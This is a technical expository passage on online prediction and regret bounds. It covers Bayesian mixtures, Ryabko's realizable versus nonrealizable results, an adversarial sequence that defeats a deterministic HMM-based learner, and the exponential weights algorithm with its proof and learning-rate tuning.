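Sometimes the class is a space of functions instead of a finite list of parameters. In the problem that Kakade and his co-authors study, the learner receives an input x in each round and forecasts an outcome whose distribution depends on f(x), for an unknown function f. The prior is a Gaussian process, under which the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel gives the covariance of the values at any two inputs, and K is the matrix of these covariances for the T inputs received. On every sequence of inputs and outcomes, the regret to a function f is at most

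½‖f‖² + ½ ln det(I + cK).

The norm ‖f‖, which is defined by the kernel, measures how complicated f is. The constant c depends on how sharply the log loss curves as f(x) changes. It is ¼ for logistic regression, a common model for binary outcomes. The bound applies only to functions with a finite norm.

The determinant term depends only on the inputs. For a linear model with d coefficients and inputs of length at most 1, it is at most (d/2) ln(1 + cT/d). This bound is about 28 nats for logistic regression with ten coefficients and 10,000 rounds. In infinite-dimensional cases the term can grow linearly in T. If the inputs lie so far apart that the values of f are nearly independent, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and every round adds about the same amount to the term. Kakade and colleagues note that this happens easily with kernels that barely enforce smoothness.

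This matters for nonstationarity because we can model drift by using the date as the input. Dates never cluster, so if the correlation between f at two dates decays as the gap between them widens, the determinant term grows in proportion to T. The bound then doesn't guarantee that average regret vanishes, even for a single well-behaved f.

### Limits of the guarantee

All these bounds compare the forecaster only with models in its class. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the running example always gives the higher probability to a repeat of the last outcome, and its loss settles at 1.13 nats per round. The variant with switching probability 0.5 loses 0.69 nats per round. A mixture of the two soon puts nearly all its weight on the variant, so its forecasts stay close to one half. Its regret is at most ln 2, as guaranteed, but it never learns the alternating pattern. It could have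 learned the pattern if its class had included an HMM that switches state every round and has nearly noiseless emissions.

The bounds also concern log loss. A learner who has to make choices will usually care about some other loss, and good forecasts by log loss do not ensure low regret for the choices based on them, as the next section shows. A known result partly links the two for any loss between 0 and a maximum L, assuming that the outcomes have a true distribution P. The learner makes the choice with the lowest expected loss under its forecast Q, and the comparator does the same under P. Merhav and Feder (1998) bounded the learner's expected regret relative to this comparator. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) restates and extends the result. The argument has three steps.

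1. In any round, the learner's choice looks at least as good as the comparator's under Q. It can be worse under P only as far as P and Q differ. Its excess expected loss is at most 2L times the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, that difference is at most √(d/2), where d is the expected excess log loss of Q over P in that round.
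3. The values of d, averaged over what P may have produced in earlier rounds, add up to D(P‖Q), the expected excess log loss over all T rounds. Because the square root is concave, the expected average regret is at most L√(2D(P‖Q)/T).

Frey et al. give the bound with half this constant, L√(D(P‖Q)/(2T)), but that version does not hold in general. Suppose the outcome is always 1 and the forecast probability of a 1 is always 0.49. Under 0–1 loss, the learner guesses 0 every time and has an average regret of 1, which exceeds their bound of 0.60 but not the 1.19 that the larger constant gives. Both bounds shrink at the same rate.

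If P is one of the models in the mixture Q and has prior weight w, D(P‖Q) is at most −ln w. With 1,000 equally weighted models and 10,000 rounds, the expected 0–1 regret is at most about 0.037 per round, or about 370 extra mistakes in total. The bound on average regret shrinks as 1/√T, although the total expected log-loss regret is at most about 6.9 nats for any number of rounds.

This bound holds in expectation under the true distribution, not on every sequence. Frey and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but it is much weaker. For the same 1,000 models and 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01, it limits the average regret only to 0.59. The bound scales as 1/√δ, and they show that this dependence cannot be substantially improved without further assumptions, by constructing a problem in which the regret is usually zero but occasionally close to its maximum.

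Applying the bound to a fixed outcome sequence means letting P give that sequence probability 1, which makes D(P‖Q) the forecaster's entire log loss, not its regret. On most sequences that loss grows linearly with T, so the bound stops shrinking. Low log-loss regret does not prevent this, because it only shows that the models in the class also had high log loss on the sequence.

### When the truth is in the class

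A forecaster can treat a class of models C as a list of possible truths or as a list of comparators. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (2010), an early paper by Ryabko, compares the two resulting problems. In the realizable case, some member of C produces the outcomes. In the non-realizable case, anything may produce them, and the forecaster only has to predict about as well as the best member of C.

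Ryabko's result is strongly favourable to Bayesians in the realizable case, where the true distribution belongs to the model class C. C may be any set of probability distributions over infinite sequences with finitely many possible outcomes per round, even an uncountable set whose members depend on the past in arbitrary ways. For any forecaster ρ, some mixture of countably many members of C has an expected log loss over T rounds that exceeds ρ's by at most 8 ln T + O(ln ln T) nats, whichever member of C is the truth. The leading term is about 74 nats after 10,000 rounds, and the average gap per round goes to zero as T grows.

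The proof chooses prior weights so that the loss each weight adds is offset by a gain over ρ. Suppose a member of C gives the sequences in some set about 2ʲ times the probability that ρ gives them. Then ρ gives the whole set a probability of at most about 2⁻ʲ. Ryabko picks members of C one at a time, each covering as much additional probability under ρ as possible, and shows that roughly 2ʲ of them cover nearly all the sequences that matter. Each then gets a weight of about 2⁻ʲ. This weight adds about j ln 2 nats of loss, which is what the chosen member gains over ρ on the sequences it covers. The logarithmic term comes from repeating the construction for every length and every j.

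The result also covers settings that no forecaster can learn to predict perfectly. If a coin's bias jumps at arbitrary times to arbitrary values, and the jumps never become rare, every forecaster will keep losing more than one who knows the bias. Ryabko's *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) shows that some mixture still achieves the lowest worst-case average loss possible in the long run.

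However, this existence theorem gives no practical way to find the right prior, which Ryabko treats as a separate problem. He also uses the sequences that are all 0s from some point on to prove that a constant cannot replace the logarithmic term. For any mixture of these sequences, the shortfall against a fair-coin forecaster grows without bound, though perhaps extremely slowly. Whether the shortfall must ever be as large as ln T is an open question.

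### When the class only supplies comparators

In the non-realizable case, by contrast, there are classes for which some forecaster has sublinear regret but every Bayesian mixture of the class has linear regret. Ryabko (2016) announced this result in *Things Bayes can't do*, and the 2019 paper gives the full construction.

There are three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. A coin lands 1 with probability p < ½ and otherwise lands 0. A reference sequence is any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the frequency of 1s converges to p at a prescribed rate. Each reference sequence x defines one comparator, which forecasts with the coin's probabilities as long as the outcomes have matched x. After the first mismatch, it forecasts 2 with certainty forever. The class C contains only these comparators, so it excludes the forecaster that always uses the coin's probabilities.

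If the outcomes follow x, the comparator for x has exactly the same loss as the coin, which averages h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) per round in the long run. For p = 0.3 this is 0.61 nats. The comparator in a sense contains all of x, but its forecasts don't use that information.

A rival from outside the class can have sublinear worst-case regret. Ryabko's rival gives one third of its weight to the coin, one third to a uniform forecast over the three outcomes, and one third to a mixture of forecasters that each predict a fixed finite opening followed by 2s. If the outcomes are all 0s and 1s, the rival loses at most ln 3 more than the coin, and so at most ln 3 more than any comparator. If the outcomes are all 2s from some point on, one of the fixed forecasters predicts the whole sequence correctly. Ryabko shows that average regret vanishes on each sequence for any positive weights on these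 forecasters. The bound can also be made uniform by giving the forecaster for each opening of length n a weight equal to the opening's probability under the coin divided by n(n+1). Regret is then at most ln 3 + ln(T(T+1)) on every sequence of T outcomes to which at least one comparator gives positive probability. On all other sequences every comparator has infinite loss, so they do not raise the worst-case regret.

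The following argument applies to any prior over C when each outcome is 0 or 1. After T rounds, each comparator has assigned the outcomes the coin's probability if its reference sequence matched the first T − 1 of them, and probability zero otherwise. The mixture's probability is therefore the coin's probability multiplied by the total prior weight of the matching comparators, and its regret is minus the logarithm of that weight. The weights of the 2^(T−1) possible sequences of T − 1 outcomes sum to 1, so at least one sequence has a weight of at most 2^−(T−1). When the outcomes begin with that sequence, the regret after T rounds is at least (T−1) ln 2, which is linear in T.

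Ryabko proves that the failure is also typical. If the reference sequence is drawn at random by tossing the coin, any mixture loses on average at least 2h(p) per round in the long run, twice the loss of the best comparator. For p = 0.3 this lower bound is 1.22 nats, more than the 1.10 nats lost by assigning each of the three outcomes probability one third.

The mixture repeatedly gives high probability to a 2 that does not appear. Suppose the prior gives each reference sequence the probability it would have under the coin, and a 1 has just occurred. In 70% of the remaining sequences there was a 0 in that place, and their comparators now forecast a 2 with certainty, so the mixture gives a 2 a probability of 0.7. No 2 appears, which eliminates those comparators, but after the next outcome others forecast a 2 with certainty.

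The same class causes no problem when one of its members generates the outcomes. The outcomes then soon depart from the reference sequence and are all 2s from that point on, which a mixture learns with little loss. The mixture does badly on long runs of 0s and 1s, to which every member gives a vanishing probability.

### What counts as Bayesian

In Ryabko's theorem, a forecaster is Bayesian if its prior is concentrated on C, the set of comparators. The rival forecaster is also a mixture with fixed prior weights, and it would count as Bayesian if C included the coin and the other forecasters it mixes. Under a looser definition, the theorem would be false and almost every forecaster would count as Bayesian. Frey and his co-authors show that, with finitely many outcomes and either log loss or 0–1 loss, any deterministic rule is optimal for some probability distribution over sequences. Ryabko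 writes that his conclusions are not about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference.

He suggests that the example defeats every way of combining the comparators, including the usual methods of prediction with expert advice, but the proof does not establish this. In each round, a learner could copy a comparator whose reference sequence had matched all the outcomes so far. It would then forecast like the coin, and if it also reserved a small, shrinking probability for a first 2, its regret would be sublinear. This learner uses only the comparators' advice, but no single prior over C would make it keep switching comparators in this way. Mixtures over sequences of experts, which a later section covers, use such switches systematically.

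The theorem cannot apply to a countable class, because the regret relative to each member is then at most −ln w. It also does not apply to HMMs with a fixed number of states, because a mixture's regret relative to them grows only as ln T. The theorem therefore gives no reason to distrust log-loss forecasts from an ordinary HMM mixture.

Based on the two theorems, Ryabko recommends making the class large enough to contain the process that produces the data, even if no forecaster can then bring its average loss down to that of the true process. The model can represent any unknown aspect of the process as an arbitrary sequence. This helps someone who knows which aspects are predictable, for example that a coin's bias stays constant between unpredictable jumps. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process would have to include every sequence, and the best worst-case forecast for that class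 gives all outcomes equal probability in every round. The alternative is to keep a smaller class and aim for low regret relative to it, but Ryabko knows of no general test for whether a mixture of its members can achieve this.

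## How an adversarial sequence defeats a learner built on finite hidden Markov models

A mixture of HMMs with a fixed number of states forecasts nearly as well, by log loss, as the best model in the mixture. An adversary can exploit three gaps in this guarantee: it means little for a learner with only one HMM, it does not ensure good forecasts of patterns that need more states than the models have, and it does not cover the guesses a learner bases on its forecasts.

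### The attack, round by round

Suppose the learner's only model is the running example (A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, B emits a 1 with probability 0.1, and the state switches with probability 0.1). The learner guesses the more probable outcome, or 0 in a tie. The adversary runs the same filter and produces whichever outcome the learner did not guess.

| Round | Probability of A | Forecast of a 1 | Guess | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome | Log loss |
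|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.756 | 1 | 0 | 0.244 | 1.411 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0 | 1 | 0.395 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 0.718 | 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 1.265 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.355 | 0 | 1 | 0.355 | 1.035 |
| 6 | 0.747 | 0.697 | 1 | 0 | 0.303 | 1.195 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0 | 1 | 0.338 | 1.085 |
| 8 | 0.734 | 0.687 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 | 1.161 |

The outcomes alternate, and the learner guesses every one wrong. (If it guessed 1 in the opening tie, the sequence would be 0, 1, 0, 1, … instead.) The probability the learner gives to the actual outcome swings less and less and settles at a value we can calculate.

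Just before an outcome, let q be the probability of the state that favours it, which is A for a 1 and B for a 0. The learner gives the outcome probability f = 0.1 + 0.8q. Reweighting turns q into 0.9q/f, and the move turns that into 0.1 + 0.72q/f. The next outcome is the opposite one, and the state that favours it has the remaining probability, 0.9 − 0.72q/f. Once the cycle has settled, this must equal q again. Substituting q = (f − 0.1)/0.8 and simplifying gives

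f² − 0.1f − 0.072 = 0, so f = (0.1 + √0.298)/2 ≈ 0.323.

The learner therefore loses −ln 0.323 ≈ 1.13 nats per round, while a forecaster who always predicts a probability of one half loses 0.69. The difference is 0.437 nats per round, or about 4,371 nats after 10,000 rounds. Under 0–1 loss, the learner makes 10,000 mistakes over those rounds, while a forecaster who always guesses the same outcome, whichever it is, makes 5,000.

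The attack produces such a simple sequence because the learner always guesses that the last outcome will repeat. After a 1, state A becomes more probable than B whenever 0.9p > 0.1(1 − p), which holds whenever p was above 0.1. The possibility of a switch always keeps p above 0.1, so a single 1 makes the learner guess 1 next, and by symmetry a single 0 makes it guess 0.

Letting the learner grow confident before each change doesn't help the adversary in this example. On the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, the learner loses more at each change, 1.49 nats, but only 0.55 nats on the round after. The average loss is 1.02 nats, and half the guesses are right.

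### An unbroken run of 1s

The same filter also does badly by log loss on a constant sequence, the easiest kind to predict. If every outcome is a 1, state A always favours the next outcome, so the settled condition becomes q = 0.1 + 0.72q/f. The same substitution gives f² − 0.9f + 0.072 = 0, whose relevant solution is f ≈ 0.811. The learner keeps losing −ln 0.811 ≈ 0.21 nats per round, or 2,092 nats after 10,000 rounds. The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster, which estimates a coin's bias from the outcomes, loses about 5.2 nats in total over the same run.

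This filter's forecast never exceeds 0.82, however much data it receives. Its guesses are still right in every round after the first, so flawed forecasts do not necessarily lead to wrong guesses.

### Fixed parameters

Both log-loss failures so far occur because the learner's switching and emission probabilities are fixed. It therefore cannot learn that the outcomes are always 1, that they alternate, or that they are tosses of a fair coin.

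An even simpler model has the same defect. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, consider a forecaster who gives a 1 probability 1/3 in every round, which amounts to an HMM with one state. A learner who acts on this forecast always guesses 0. If the outcomes are all 1s, it is always wrong, and "always guess 1" is always right. (The paper names the all-zero sequence here, apparently by a slip, since the learner would be right every time on that sequence.)

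A prior over the parameters removes this cause. The mixture of Han, Jiang and Wu has a regret of at most 35 nats over 10,000 rounds relative to every two-state HMM with binary outcomes. One of those HMMs predicts the alternating sequence perfectly, so the mixture's total loss on that sequence is at most 35 nats. Suppose a learner always guesses the outcome that is more probable under the mixture. Each wrong guess adds at least ln 2 nats to the loss, because the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half. The learner therefore makes at most 50 mistakes in the 10,000 rounds.

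The prior has to give the right parameters some probability, though. Someone who thinks of states as lasting regimes may well rule out switching probabilities above one half, and then the learner can't learn the alternation from any amount of data.

### Too few states

If a sequence repeats with least period p, an HMM needs at least p states to forecast it with certainty, whatever parameters it learns. For example, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … has least period 3, so the HMM needs at least three states.

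1. Suppose an HMM generates the sequence with certainty. If it can be in state s at some date, everything it emits from s onwards must match the rest of the sequence from that date.
2. The sequence looks different from each of the p positions in its cycle. If the HMM could be in s at two different positions, s would have to generate two different continuations with certainty, which is impossible.
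3. So each position needs at least one state of its own, which makes at least p states.

The argument also covers an HMM that becomes certain only after some number of rounds, because we can start counting rounds at that point. We can also describe the shortage in terms of information. An HMM's past affects its future only through its state, and one of k states carries at most ln k nats. An observer who has seen a full cycle knows the sequence's current position in it, which provides ln p nats of information about the rest of the sequence.

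An HMM with fewer than p states cannot give probability 1 to a stretch of 2p outcomes from the sequence, whatever its starting beliefs. The probability it gives such a stretch varies continuously with its parameters and starting beliefs, which range over a closed and bounded set, so it has a maximum c, which is below 1. Each new stretch of 2p rounds therefore adds at least ln(1/c) nats to the HMM's log loss. A machine with p states that steps through the cycle has zero log loss, so the gap grows linearly with T. Averaging over many HMMs of the smaller size does not close the gap because, as Koolen and de Rooij note, a mixture never gives the data a higher probability than its best member does.

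The size of the gap depends on the pattern. On 0, 0, 1, a good two-state machine emits 0 in its first state, which it leaves with probability one half, and 1 in its second, which it always leaves. It loses ln 4 nats per cycle, or 0.46 per round. If the pattern is fifty 0s followed by a 1, a 50-state machine needs only one state that it leaves at random, and can lose no more than ln 4 nats in 51 rounds, or 0.027 per round. Irregular patterns are much worse. A two-state mixture that stays within 35 nats of every two-state HMM can give only a few of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ blocks of 10,000 outcomes much more than their equal share of probability. So for over 99.9% of blocks, even the best two-state HMM loses at least 0.688 nats per round when the block repeats forever, which is hardly better than a fair-coin forecast.

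This does not contradict the guarantee for mixtures, since the winning machine has more states than any model in the mixture. Limiting how many past outcomes a forecaster can use is a different restriction, because an HMM's filter depends on the whole past, but it can be even more damaging. Mohri and colleagues report that a learner that can use only the last L outcomes cannot guarantee an average regret below the order of 1/√L, even against fixed choices. The learner in the running example is an extreme case, since its guess depends on only one outcome.

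### Good forecasts, bad guesses

The remaining cause is the 0–1 loss, which is unrelated to HMMs. Under this loss, the learner's guess flips when its forecast crosses one half, so even the smallest deviation from one half determines the guess.

The learner again starts with equal weight on the running example and on the variant that amounts to a fair coin. On the alternating sequence, its forecasts approach the coin's, and the probability it gives to a 1 is 0.497 in round 11 and 0.49996 in round 21. But the coin variant gives both outcomes equal probability, so the running example's tiny remaining weight determines every guess, and in exact arithmetic the learner is wrong in every round forever.

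The same can happen with any prior, however rich, that gives the fair coin some positive weight w. Suppose the adversary always produces the outcome that the learner did not guess. The learner gives this outcome a probability of ½ − δₜ, where δₜ ≥ 0 is the tilt of its forecast in round t. Its log loss exceeds the coin's by −ln(1 − 2δₜ), which is at least 2δₜ. The total excess can be no more than −ln w, the price of the coin's prior weight, so

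Σₜ δₜ ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

With w = 1/1,000, the tilts add up to at most 3.45 over any number of rounds, so at most 345 forecasts can differ from one half by 0.01 or more. The forecasts must therefore approach one half, where they are about as good as any that the models in the prior could supply. The learner still loses every 0–1 bet, because a tilt of δ adds only about 2δ nats to its log loss but, however small δ is, adds half a mistake more than a coin toss would on average.

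We can show that the guesses are at fault by keeping the forecasts and changing only the response. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* does this with the forecaster that starts from a uniform prior over a coin's bias, which it calls the Polya urn model. In round t, the forecast probability of a 1 is the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by t + 1. Instead of always guessing the likelier outcome, the learner can guess 1 with odds of e^((2f − 1)√T) to 1, where f is the forecast probability of a 1. This noisy response is close to a coin toss when f is within about 1/√T of one half, and nearly deterministic when f is far from one half. The table compares the two responses on 10,000 rounds of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where always guessing 1 or always guessing 0 makes 5,000 mistakes.

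| Forecaster | Log loss above a fair coin's | Mistakes, guessing the likelier outcome | Expected mistakes, noisy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4,371 nats | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Polya urn | 4.4 nats | 10,000 | about 5,076 |

The urn's forecasts are excellent by log loss, but a learner who acts directly on them is always wrong. With the noisy response, the same forecasts lead to only 76 more mistakes than a constant guess. Noise does not help the learner in the running example, because the response is random only near one half and that learner's forecasts stay near 0.32 and 0.68, so it keeps making the same wrong guesses. Low regret here requires both a forecast that stops favouring the wrong outcome and a response that does not exaggerate any remaining preference.

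The urn's forecasts look well calibrated only when we group them all together. After the first few rounds, they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and half of the outcomes are 1s. But forecasts above one half always precede a 0, and forecasts of exactly one half always precede a 1. This pattern barely affects log loss but completely determines 0–1 loss.

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* comes close to this point. It notes that ordinary Bayesian updating achieves the regret bound when the error is log loss, but that other measures of error require other updates. It also suggests, without working it out, that this difference could matter if the world is fundamentally unpredictable. The urn example supports this suggestion. When no model in the prior can predict the outcomes, good forecasts are easy to achieve but do not prevent bad guesses.

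Of the three causes, only the shortage of states is specific to finite HMMs, though other forecasters with limited memory have similar trouble. Fixed parameters weaken any learner that relies on a single model. The flip at one half affects every deterministic learner, Bayesian or not, by the T/2 argument given earlier, and no choice of prior removes it.

### What the adversary has to know

To run the full attack, the adversary needs the learner's models, prior and tie-breaking rule, and enough computing power to repeat its calculations. Partial knowledge can still cause linear regret. If the adversary predicts a fraction a of the learner's guesses, the learner makes aT mistakes in T rounds, while the better constant guess is wrong at most T/2 times. The regret is therefore at least (a − ½)T, so an adversary who is right 55% of the time causes the learner to make at least 50 more mistakes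 per 1,000 rounds than the better constant guess would.

Keeping a deterministic rule secret also helps little against an adversary who can see past guesses. Suppose the adversary knows only that the learner follows one of a million rules. In each round, it can work out what each remaining rule would guess and produce the opposite of the majority's guess. Each time the learner guesses correctly, at least half of the remaining rules are ruled out. A million can be halved only 19 times before fewer than two rules remain, so the learner guesses correctly at most 19 times and is wrong in every other round.

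For any deterministic rule, exactly one of the 2ᵀ binary sequences of length T makes every guess wrong. Fair coin tosses are unlikely to produce that sequence when T is large, since the probability of twenty straight mistakes is about one in a million. But a regular process can produce a bad sequence without an adversary. A commenter on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* gives an example in which two horses win in turn, one expert always backs the first horse, and another always backs the second. Each expert is right 50% of the time, but a bettor who follows the expert with more successes, tossing a coin when they are level, is right only 25% of the time.

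### Reply one: enlarge the prior

A Bayesian would naturally reply that the learner should have included alternation among its possible models, because it would then have detected the pattern. Ryabko likewise advises using a large model class, and this works very well for regular sequences.

Suppose the learner's prior covers every repeating cycle, giving cycles of length p a total weight of 1/(p(p+1)), divided equally among the 2ᵖ possible blocks. Each cycle is a finite HMM with p states and no noise. If one of these models, with prior weight w, predicts a sequence with certainty, the learner's total log loss on that sequence is at most −ln w. Each mistake adds at least ln 2 to the loss, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) = p + log₂(p(p+1)) mistakes, however long the sequence. This allows at most four mistakes on an alternating sequence and 113 on a cycle of length 100.

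An infinite HMM avoids a fixed number of states by using a prior that allows new ones to appear as the data require. According to Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, a single extreme observation can corrupt the learner's beliefs about the current regime and also cause the standard online versions to create a spurious one. Removing the limit on states therefore fixes one kind of misspecification but makes another more harmful, since the model must still separate noise from real changes of regime.

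Enlarging the prior does not reduce the number of mistakes against an adversary who knows the new prior. The adversary recomputes its sequence, and the learner is again wrong in every round. No model in the prior predicts the new sequence with certainty, because the learner would then make only finitely many mistakes. In fact, the total log loss of a model with prior weight w can be at most −ln w nats lower than that of a fair coin. As the prior grows, the adversary's sequence must therefore look more and more like coin tossing under the learner's models.

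Adding the hypothesis that the outcome will always be the opposite of the learner's guess would not defeat the adversary. If the learner was about to guess 0 and believed this hypothesis, it would guess 1 instead, and the adversary would produce a 0. The hypothesis refers to the learner's own rule, and changing the prior changes that rule. One commenter on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* raises a related difficulty about priors over models, priors over those priors, and so on. The hierarchy has to stop somewhere, and the top level can be wrong too.

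A more cautious version of the reply is to enlarge the prior only when the data look wrong. In the comments on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, a defender of Bayesianism says that a score far worse than the best hypothesis predicts is a sign that something is wrong. This check would catch the attack on the running example. If the HMM is true, the last outcome repeats with probability 0.756, so the learner expects to lose at most 0.56 nats per round, about half of the 1.13 it actually loses. But the check would not catch the attack on a learner whose prior includes the fair coin, because that learner loses about 0.69 nats per round, as the fair-coin hypothesis predicts. It could detect the problem by checking its guesses instead, since it would see twenty mistakes in a row, but the adversary could then work against any deterministic change it made in response.

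Randomisation does change the result. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025), for example, puts the prior on the adversary's future actions, and its learner acts on a random draw from that prior.

### Reply two: nature is not hostile

The other reply is that the attack works but doesn't matter. Another commenter on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* asks, "How often is reality custom tailored to make the algorithm fail?" On this view, we should care about the expected result, and outcomes in nature don't depend on what we are going to guess.

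The learner does benefit from its model when the model is true. In the running example, it then guesses correctly 75.6% of the time, while a constant guess is right about half the time. More generally, Mohri and colleagues prove that a learner who best responds to the true distribution has an expected regret of at most zero against fixed choices. In the example, the learner gains 0.256 per round over a constant guess when the model holds and loses 0.5 per round under attack, so it comes out ahead unless the attack occupies more than about a third of the rounds.

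The reply that no opponent is choosing the sequence is more convincing when the learner has a rich prior. For a learner who knows only the running example, the worst sequence is simple alternation, which can occur without an opponent. Some apple trees, for example, crop heavily one year and lightly the next. For a learner with a rich prior, the worst sequence looks random under every model it has considered, yet tracks its own guesses perfectly. An indifferent process is very unlikely to produce such a sequence. The two replies are therefore much stronger together, because a large prior handles the regular sequences and the absence of an opponent makes the others improbable.

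But a learner can do badly just because its model is wrong, even if the sequence was chosen without knowledge of the learner's rule. Mohri and colleagues trained a small transformer, a neural network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, on binary sequences in which a 1 had probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. On new sequences with the same pattern, acting on its forecasts gave an average regret of about −0.16, clearly better than any fixed guess. They also tested it with the two halves in reverse order. A learner that kept predicting the original pattern on those sequences would be right only a third of the time and have an average regret of about +0.17.

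The claim that the sequence is not adversarial is also an assumption about the future, and past outcomes cannot confirm it. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes computing the past frequency of 1s, which is possible whatever process produced them, from using that frequency to predict the next outcome. Using it this way requires assuming that the process stays stable, and no statistic of past outcomes can show how stable it will remain. Worst-case guarantees for the sequence that occurs do not need this assumption, but a defender of HMMs needs some version of it, perhaps that regimes keep changing at the same rate.

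The assumption is reasonable in many settings, such as forecasting ice-cream sales, because the weather does not respond to the forecaster's model. It is much less reasonable when someone gains from the learner's mistakes. A goalkeeper facing penalties, a bank screening for fraud and a trader whose orders others can anticipate all deal with people who have a reason to learn their rule. Those people can exploit a predictable guess even if the forecast behind it is as good as the evidence allows.

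## How sublinear regret against fixed strategies is proved

Exponential weights uses an idea similar to the noisy response. It works with any finite list of experts, and its regret guarantee holds for every outcome sequence. The method is also called Hedge, multiplicative weights or randomised weighted majority. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) credits it to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). The textbook *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls its small regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

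### The algorithm

The learner stores one weight for each of N experts, and every weight starts at 1. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw one expert at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and copy its choice.
2. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round.

The number η > 0 is the learning rate. An expert's weight is always e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far. The learner updates the weight of every expert, including those it did not draw, so it has to know what each would have lost.

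Suppose the experts are "always guess 1" and "always guess 0", the loss is 0–1, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0. With η = ln 2, each mistake halves the weight of the expert that made it.

| Round | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "always 0" | Chance of guessing 1 | Outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |

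The expected total loss is 1.63 and the better expert's total loss is 1, so the expected regret is 0.63. After round 3 the weights are 0.5 and 0.25.

### Following the sum of the weights

The proof, which Wu and colleagues give in full, compares two estimates of the total weight. Let W be the total weight after T rounds, M the learner's expected total loss, and L* the total loss of the best expert. The loss in each round lies between 0 and 1.

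1. The best expert alone has weight e^(−ηL*), so W ≥ e^(−ηL*).
2. In each round, the total weight is multiplied by the average of e^(−ηℓ) over the experts, each counted by its chance of being drawn. If the learner's expected loss in the round is m, this average is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), by a result called Hoeffding's lemma. The total weight starts at N, so W ≤ N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
3. Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

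M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The term η²/8 in step 2 accounts for differences among the experts' losses. If every expert had the same loss m, the average would be exactly e^(−ηm). If the losses differ but have mean m, the average is higher, because the exponential curve bends upwards. The term is η²/2 times the largest possible variance of the losses, which is ¼ because they lie between 0 and 1.

In the three-round example, the bound is 1 + 0.26 = 1.26, twice the actual expected regret. The proof requires no assumptions about how the outcomes are generated.

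The same sum also gives a lower bound on the learner's loss. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average in step 2 is at least e^(−ηm), so W ≥ N·e^(−ηM). No expert's weight exceeds e^(−ηL*), so W ≤ N·e^(−ηL*). Together these give M ≥ L*, so with a fixed learning rate, the learner's expected loss is at least the best expert's on every sequence. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-case lower bounds in online learning*, credit this result to Gofer and Mansour and extend it to learning rates that change over time. On fifty 1s followed by fifty 0s, a learner with the two constant guesses as experts has an expected loss of at least 50, while a comparator that switches guesses once loses nothing.

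### Choosing the learning rate

The two terms of the bound pull in opposite directions. A small η makes (ln N)/η large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts. A large η makes ηT/8 large, because the learner reacts too strongly to each outcome. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. With a billion experts, the bound rises only to 322, or 0.032 per round. It triples because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of experts, and ln 10⁹ is nine times ln 10. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01, the learner needs about 11,500 rounds with ten experts and about 104,000 with a billion. However, with a billion experts, the basic algorithm has to update a billion weights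 in every round.

These bounds are on expected regret. The earlier result about fresh draws extends them to actual regret, because the weights depend on the outcomes and not on the learner's own draws. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the actual regret is below 260 with probability at least 99%.

Setting η too high or too low by a factor of c multiplies the regret bound by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of 2 and about 5 for a factor of 10, so a moderate error does little harm. But η has to shrink as T grows, or the term ηT/8 grows linearly in T. As η goes to infinity, the method becomes the rule of following whichever expert is ahead, which was wrong in every round of the alternating sequence. With the tuned rate and the two constant guesses as experts, the learner makes about 5,029 mistakes on average over 10,000 rounds of that sequence, compared with 5,000 for either constant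 guess.

The bound improves when some expert is good. For losses between 0 and 1, e^(−ηℓ) is at most 1 − (1 − e^(−η))ℓ. Using this in step 2 instead of Hoeffding's lemma gives

M ≤ (ηL* + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η)).

If the best of ten experts makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, a learner who sets η to about 0.19 has an expected regret of at most 23 instead of 107. This requires knowing the best expert's total loss, L*, beforehand. Guzmán et al. describe a rate that uses the best expert's loss so far and gives regret of order √(L* ln N) + ln N.

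### Learners who do not randomise

Suppose choices are numbers and the loss is convex, meaning the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. The learner can then report the weighted average of the experts' numbers instead of drawing an expert at random. Its loss is at most the expected loss of the random draw, so the same bound holds.

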